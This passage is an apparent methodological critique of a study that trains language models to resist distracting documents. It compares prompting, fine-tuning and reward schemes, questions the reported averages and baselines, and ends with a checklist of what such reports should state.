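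The researchers then tried to make three of the smaller models more robust. Their training data pairs questions with distractors and sometimes with a hint, a short text that helps with the question without giving the answer. They compared a better prompt, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and two kinds of reinforcement learning. One kind rewards only right answers, while the other adds a "rationale-aware" reward when the model copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A judge model checks that part against the reference. The table shows ordinary averages over the 11 datasets with hard negatives, calculated from the published scores.

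| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| Better prompt | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Reward for answers | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Reward for answers and evidence | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

Rewarding answers raised the scores of the two smaller models by 6 and 13 points, and rewarding evidence as well added 2 to 3 points for each of the three. The evidence reward makes sense because a reward for correct answers alone is the same whether the model read the right passage, remembered the fact or guessed. The improvement is consistent but modest. The published gain of 306% for the 8-billion-parameter model is again in the harmonic mean, while the ordinary average rose by 58%.

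Another published gain is probably wrong. The paper reports an average of 55.5 for the trained Qwen3-4B with random documents, a gain of 55%, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.6, a gain of 25%.

The untrained baselines also differ between the main test and the training experiments, although the appendix lists the same Qwen models for both. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B averages 40.3 in the main results against 34.4 in the training results, and Qwen3-30B averages 40.5 against 50.3. These gaps are several times larger than the gain from the evidence reward. After training, Qwen3-4B scores 42.9, which is 8.5 points above the training-results baseline and 2.6 above the main-results one.

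The researchers generated the hard negatives for training and testing with the same procedure. They checked that the training and test texts were not similar, but a model could still learn to recognise the style of generated distractors. Scoring the trained models separately on retrieved documents would show how much of the gain carries over. Results on the three document datasets, whose hard negatives came from other sources, suggest that much of it does. The evidence reward raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on them from 21.1 to 22.8, from 26.0 to 45.0 and from 8.1 to 30.3. Rewarding answers alone did slightly better on all three, at 26.9, 47.0 and 34.3.

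### What a report should state

A reader can judge a distractor test only if its report includes the following:

- the number of hard distractors per question and their length in tokens
- their share of the input, and what fills the rest
- their source, including the retriever or the model and prompt that produced them
- who or what checked that they were wrong, how much of each document the check covered, how many it rejected, and how many errors people found in a sample of those that passed
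- the score with random documents of the same total length
- the score with the gold evidence alone, from the same model version and settings
- the number of questions and runs, and how many marks changed in each direction between conditions
- the marking method, its error rates in both directions, and the score for each dataset in points before any averaging
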